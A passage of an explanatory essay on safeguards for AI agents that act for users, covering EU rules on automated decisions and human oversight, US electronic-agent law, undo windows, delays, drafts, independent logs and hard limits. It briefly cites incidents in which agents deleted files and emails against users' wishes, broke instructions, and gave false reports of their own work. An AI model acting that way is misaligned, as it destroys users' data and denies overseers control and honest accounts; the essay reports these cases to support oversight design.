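However, the traveller probably can't use Article 22 to demand that statement. The article would apply if an airline's automated fraud check refused the booking, because that is a decision about the traveller, but here the agent was choosing on the traveller's instructions. A lawyer might argue that the agent's provider processed personal data and committed the traveller to a contract, which is a legal effect. Even if that argument succeeded, the traveller would get a human review by the provider, which can't make the airline refund the ticket.

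Much about these rights is unsettled, even where they clearly apply. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) point out that scholars still debate whether EU law contains a general right to explanation, and that the legal texts don't tell designers what a system must do.

### What the EU AI Act adds, and when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

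Article 14 also names automation bias and requires makers to help supervisors stay aware of it. Awareness alone is a limited remedy, because the training in Skitka's experiment didn't help students notice events that the aid had missed.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems and the decision seriously affects them. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

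The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems just before they were due to start in August 2026. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include education and employment. It will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to another law firm, Garrigues.

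It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86. It is in a different chapter, with an original start date of 2 August 2026, but it covers only decisions involving the Annex III systems. A company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until the postponed rules apply.

Neither article is likely to help the traveller at any date, because booking one's own flight isn't among the uses in Annex III. They would help a job applicant screened by an employer's AI system. The applicant could demand an explanation, and the employer, whose system had made the mistake, would have to provide it.

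### Mistakes made with another party's software

An American law comes closer to the problem. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model law that nearly every US state has adopted. It covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that can act in a transaction without a person reviewing each action. Section 10 lets an individual escape the effect of a mistake made in dealing with such a program if the program gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must

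- promptly tell the other party about the mistake and that they didn't intend to be bound;
- take reasonable steps to return whatever they received;
- not have used it or benefited from it.

Suppose someone types 11 tickets when they want one, and the airline's website charges them immediately without a confirmation page. Section 10 would let them cancel the purchase if they act quickly.

Section 10 fits the Lisbon booking badly. It protects an individual who makes a mistake in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person", whereas here the traveller's own agent chose the fare. The traveller might argue that an agent's mistake should count as its user's. But the airline's website probably displayed a confirmation page with the fare conditions, and the agent clicked through it. If so, the website gave an opportunity to correct the mistake, although no human saw it.

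Confirmation pages have protected buyers because a person had to look at them, and buyers lose that protection when an agent completes the page for them. Where section 10 doesn't apply, the outcome depends on the contract and the ordinary law of mistake. A traveller who asked for any fare under £600 and got one would have a weak case under either.

All these laws assume the person and the software are on opposite sides. When a user's own agent makes the mistake, the user mostly has to rely on the airline's cancellation terms, whatever the agent's provider has promised, and safeguards set up before the agent acted.

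### Undo works only if somebody notices in time

Lyons and colleagues describe Almada's proposal to design systems for contestation from the start, so that people need fewer appeals later. For agents, the simplest way to do this is to prefer actions that the user can reverse. Shi and DiFranzo suggest telling users beforehand which actions they can reverse, which would need compensation and which are final. Users can reverse removing an item from a shopping basket, for example. Shi and DiFranzo say a non-refundable ticket may need compensation, because cancelling it doesn't bring the money back.

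Lemkin's rollback is good evidence that undo can work even when the agent has broken an instruction and misreported what is possible, but it is only one case, and it depended on a copy the agent hadn't destroyed. A backup is safe only if the agent can't reach it. SmarterArticles describes a case from a study by Qu and colleagues in which Claude Code, asked to clean up some files, deleted the only copy of a file of passwords.

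An undo feature also has to last long enough for the user to notice the mistake. Replit's current *Data recovery* documentation page lists seven days of history for live databases on the Core plan. That is plenty if an app stops working, but not if an agent has altered a few records that nobody will read for a month. The traveller has the same problem if the conference rejects the talk in two weeks, because a seven-day right to cancel will have expired by then.

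The rule for when to check can be adapted to show what an undo feature is worth:

saving = p × n × r × L

As before, p is the chance of an error and L is the loss it causes. The chance of noticing the error in time is n, and r is the share of the loss that undoing recovers. If a booking has a 5% chance of an error that costs £400, and an 80% chance that the error is noticed in time, a full refund would save £16 per booking on average. If the airline refunded only a tenth, the saving would be £1.60.

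Keeping a booking reversible can also cost money. The refundable seat costs £42 more than the other one but returns £590 if the traveller cancels, so it is cheaper on average if the chance of cancelling is above about 7% (42 ÷ 590). A speaker still waiting for the conference's decision could easily have a higher chance of cancelling, but the agent can't estimate that chance well without information about the talk.

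Many actions have effects that an undo feature can't reverse. Shi and DiFranzo point out that developers can restore the previous version of a program but can't take back a release that other people have already copied. Similarly, an undo button in the agent's software doesn't make a professor forget an email or let a traveller recall a payment.

### Delays and drafts

A delay avoids this objection because it comes before the action. If an email waits in the outbox for ten minutes, the user can delete it there instead of trying to recall it after it is sent. An agent could likewise fill in the airline's payment page, send the traveller the details and wait an hour before paying.

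What happens at the end of the hour matters a lot. Suppose there is a 6% chance of a £400 error, and a traveller who checks will catch 80% of errors. Checking takes £3 worth of time. The fare also has a 5% chance of rising by £50 during the hour, which costs £2.50 on average.

| If the traveller doesn't respond | Chance that the traveller looks | Value of errors caught | Cost of looking and waiting | Net value |
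|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | 50% | £9.60 | £4.00 | £5.60 |
| The agent keeps waiting | 100% | £19.20 | £5.50 | £13.70 |

The first design treats silence as consent, but a busy user may assume an unopened message is unimportant. The second requires an answer, which protects the traveller better but could lose them the fare if they are on a plane or asleep. The table leaves out that risk, which would shrink the second design's advantage. Paying by default therefore makes more sense for cheap purchases than for expensive ones.

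An agent that prepares a draft waits for the user to act on it. The draft also shows exactly what will happen, whereas a permission prompt may show only a command. The Virginia Tech students wanted this kind of preview before the agent sent their email. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman about a client who wanted to automate messages to investors. The AI wrote good drafts but couldn't tell when an investor was losing interest, so a person had to decide whether to send each one.

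This evidence shows that people want drafts and can have information the agent lacks, but not how many mistakes they would catch. Someone who receives forty drafts a day may well approve them as carelessly as Claude Code's users approve prompts, so an agent should reserve drafts for important messages.

### Logs that the agent can't change

An independent log can expose false reports, as one did in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study of coding sessions. However, few of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed kept or audited such a log.

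A log must record more than clicks to be useful in a dispute. Shi and DiFranzo recommend linking each important action to the request behind it, the permission it relied on, the data it affected and any checks made. Each action should also have a reference number, so that someone making a complaint can identify it without seeing the agent's other actions.

In the Lisbon booking, the log should include the fare conditions as they appeared at payment. The user could then use it to show the agent's provider that "non-refundable" was on the screen and that the agent never asked about it. This would not persuade the airline, which sold the ticket on the terms it displayed.

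A log can't stop an agent, as Yue found while she watched the commands go by. It also creates a privacy risk, because a complete record of an agent that reads email and fills in forms will contain private messages and passport details. Shi and DiFranzo recommend restricting who can see each part and deleting records after a set period. That period has to be long enough for mistakes to be discovered, which for the traveller means more than two weeks.

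### Limits that don't depend on the agent's memory

After Lemkin's complaint, Replit separated an app's development database from the one that holds its live data. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database. This is much safer than an instruction, because it still holds if the agent forgets or misreads what the user wanted. But when the user publishes a new version, changes to the structure of the development database also apply to the live one, so if the agent has deleted a table while building, publishing can delete the live table too.

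Limits on speed can also give people time to react. An agent that deletes 20 emails every five seconds will delete 720 in the three minutes between Yue's first message and her last. With a limit of 20 deletions an hour, it would delete 20 in that time, and the user could stop it before the next batch.

A limit has to fit the harm the user wants to avoid. A £600 limit on a payment card would stop a £900 purchase but not the £548 one. The traveller would need a separate rule, such as "never buy anything non-refundable without asking me". To enforce it, the software would have to recognise fare conditions reliably, which is harder than comparing two prices.

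Limits that users write themselves can be too weak. Yan's participants mostly chose rules that made the assistant ask for approval, and then often gave it. Firm prohibitions, like those that Soteria enforces, are more promising because they don't depend on the user's answer.

Permissions should also expire. Shi and DiFranzo warn that an agent's authority can grow when software remembers permissions a user gave for one task. A traveller who lets an agent use a card to book one trip hasn't necessarily agreed to let it pay for the next.

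These limits matter most for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or a message. A spending limit caps what the traveller can lose. A cap on the number of messages is less effective, since a single email to the wrong person can do most of the damage. It is better to restrict whom the agent may write to, and to let it send freely only to people who would easily forgive a mistake.
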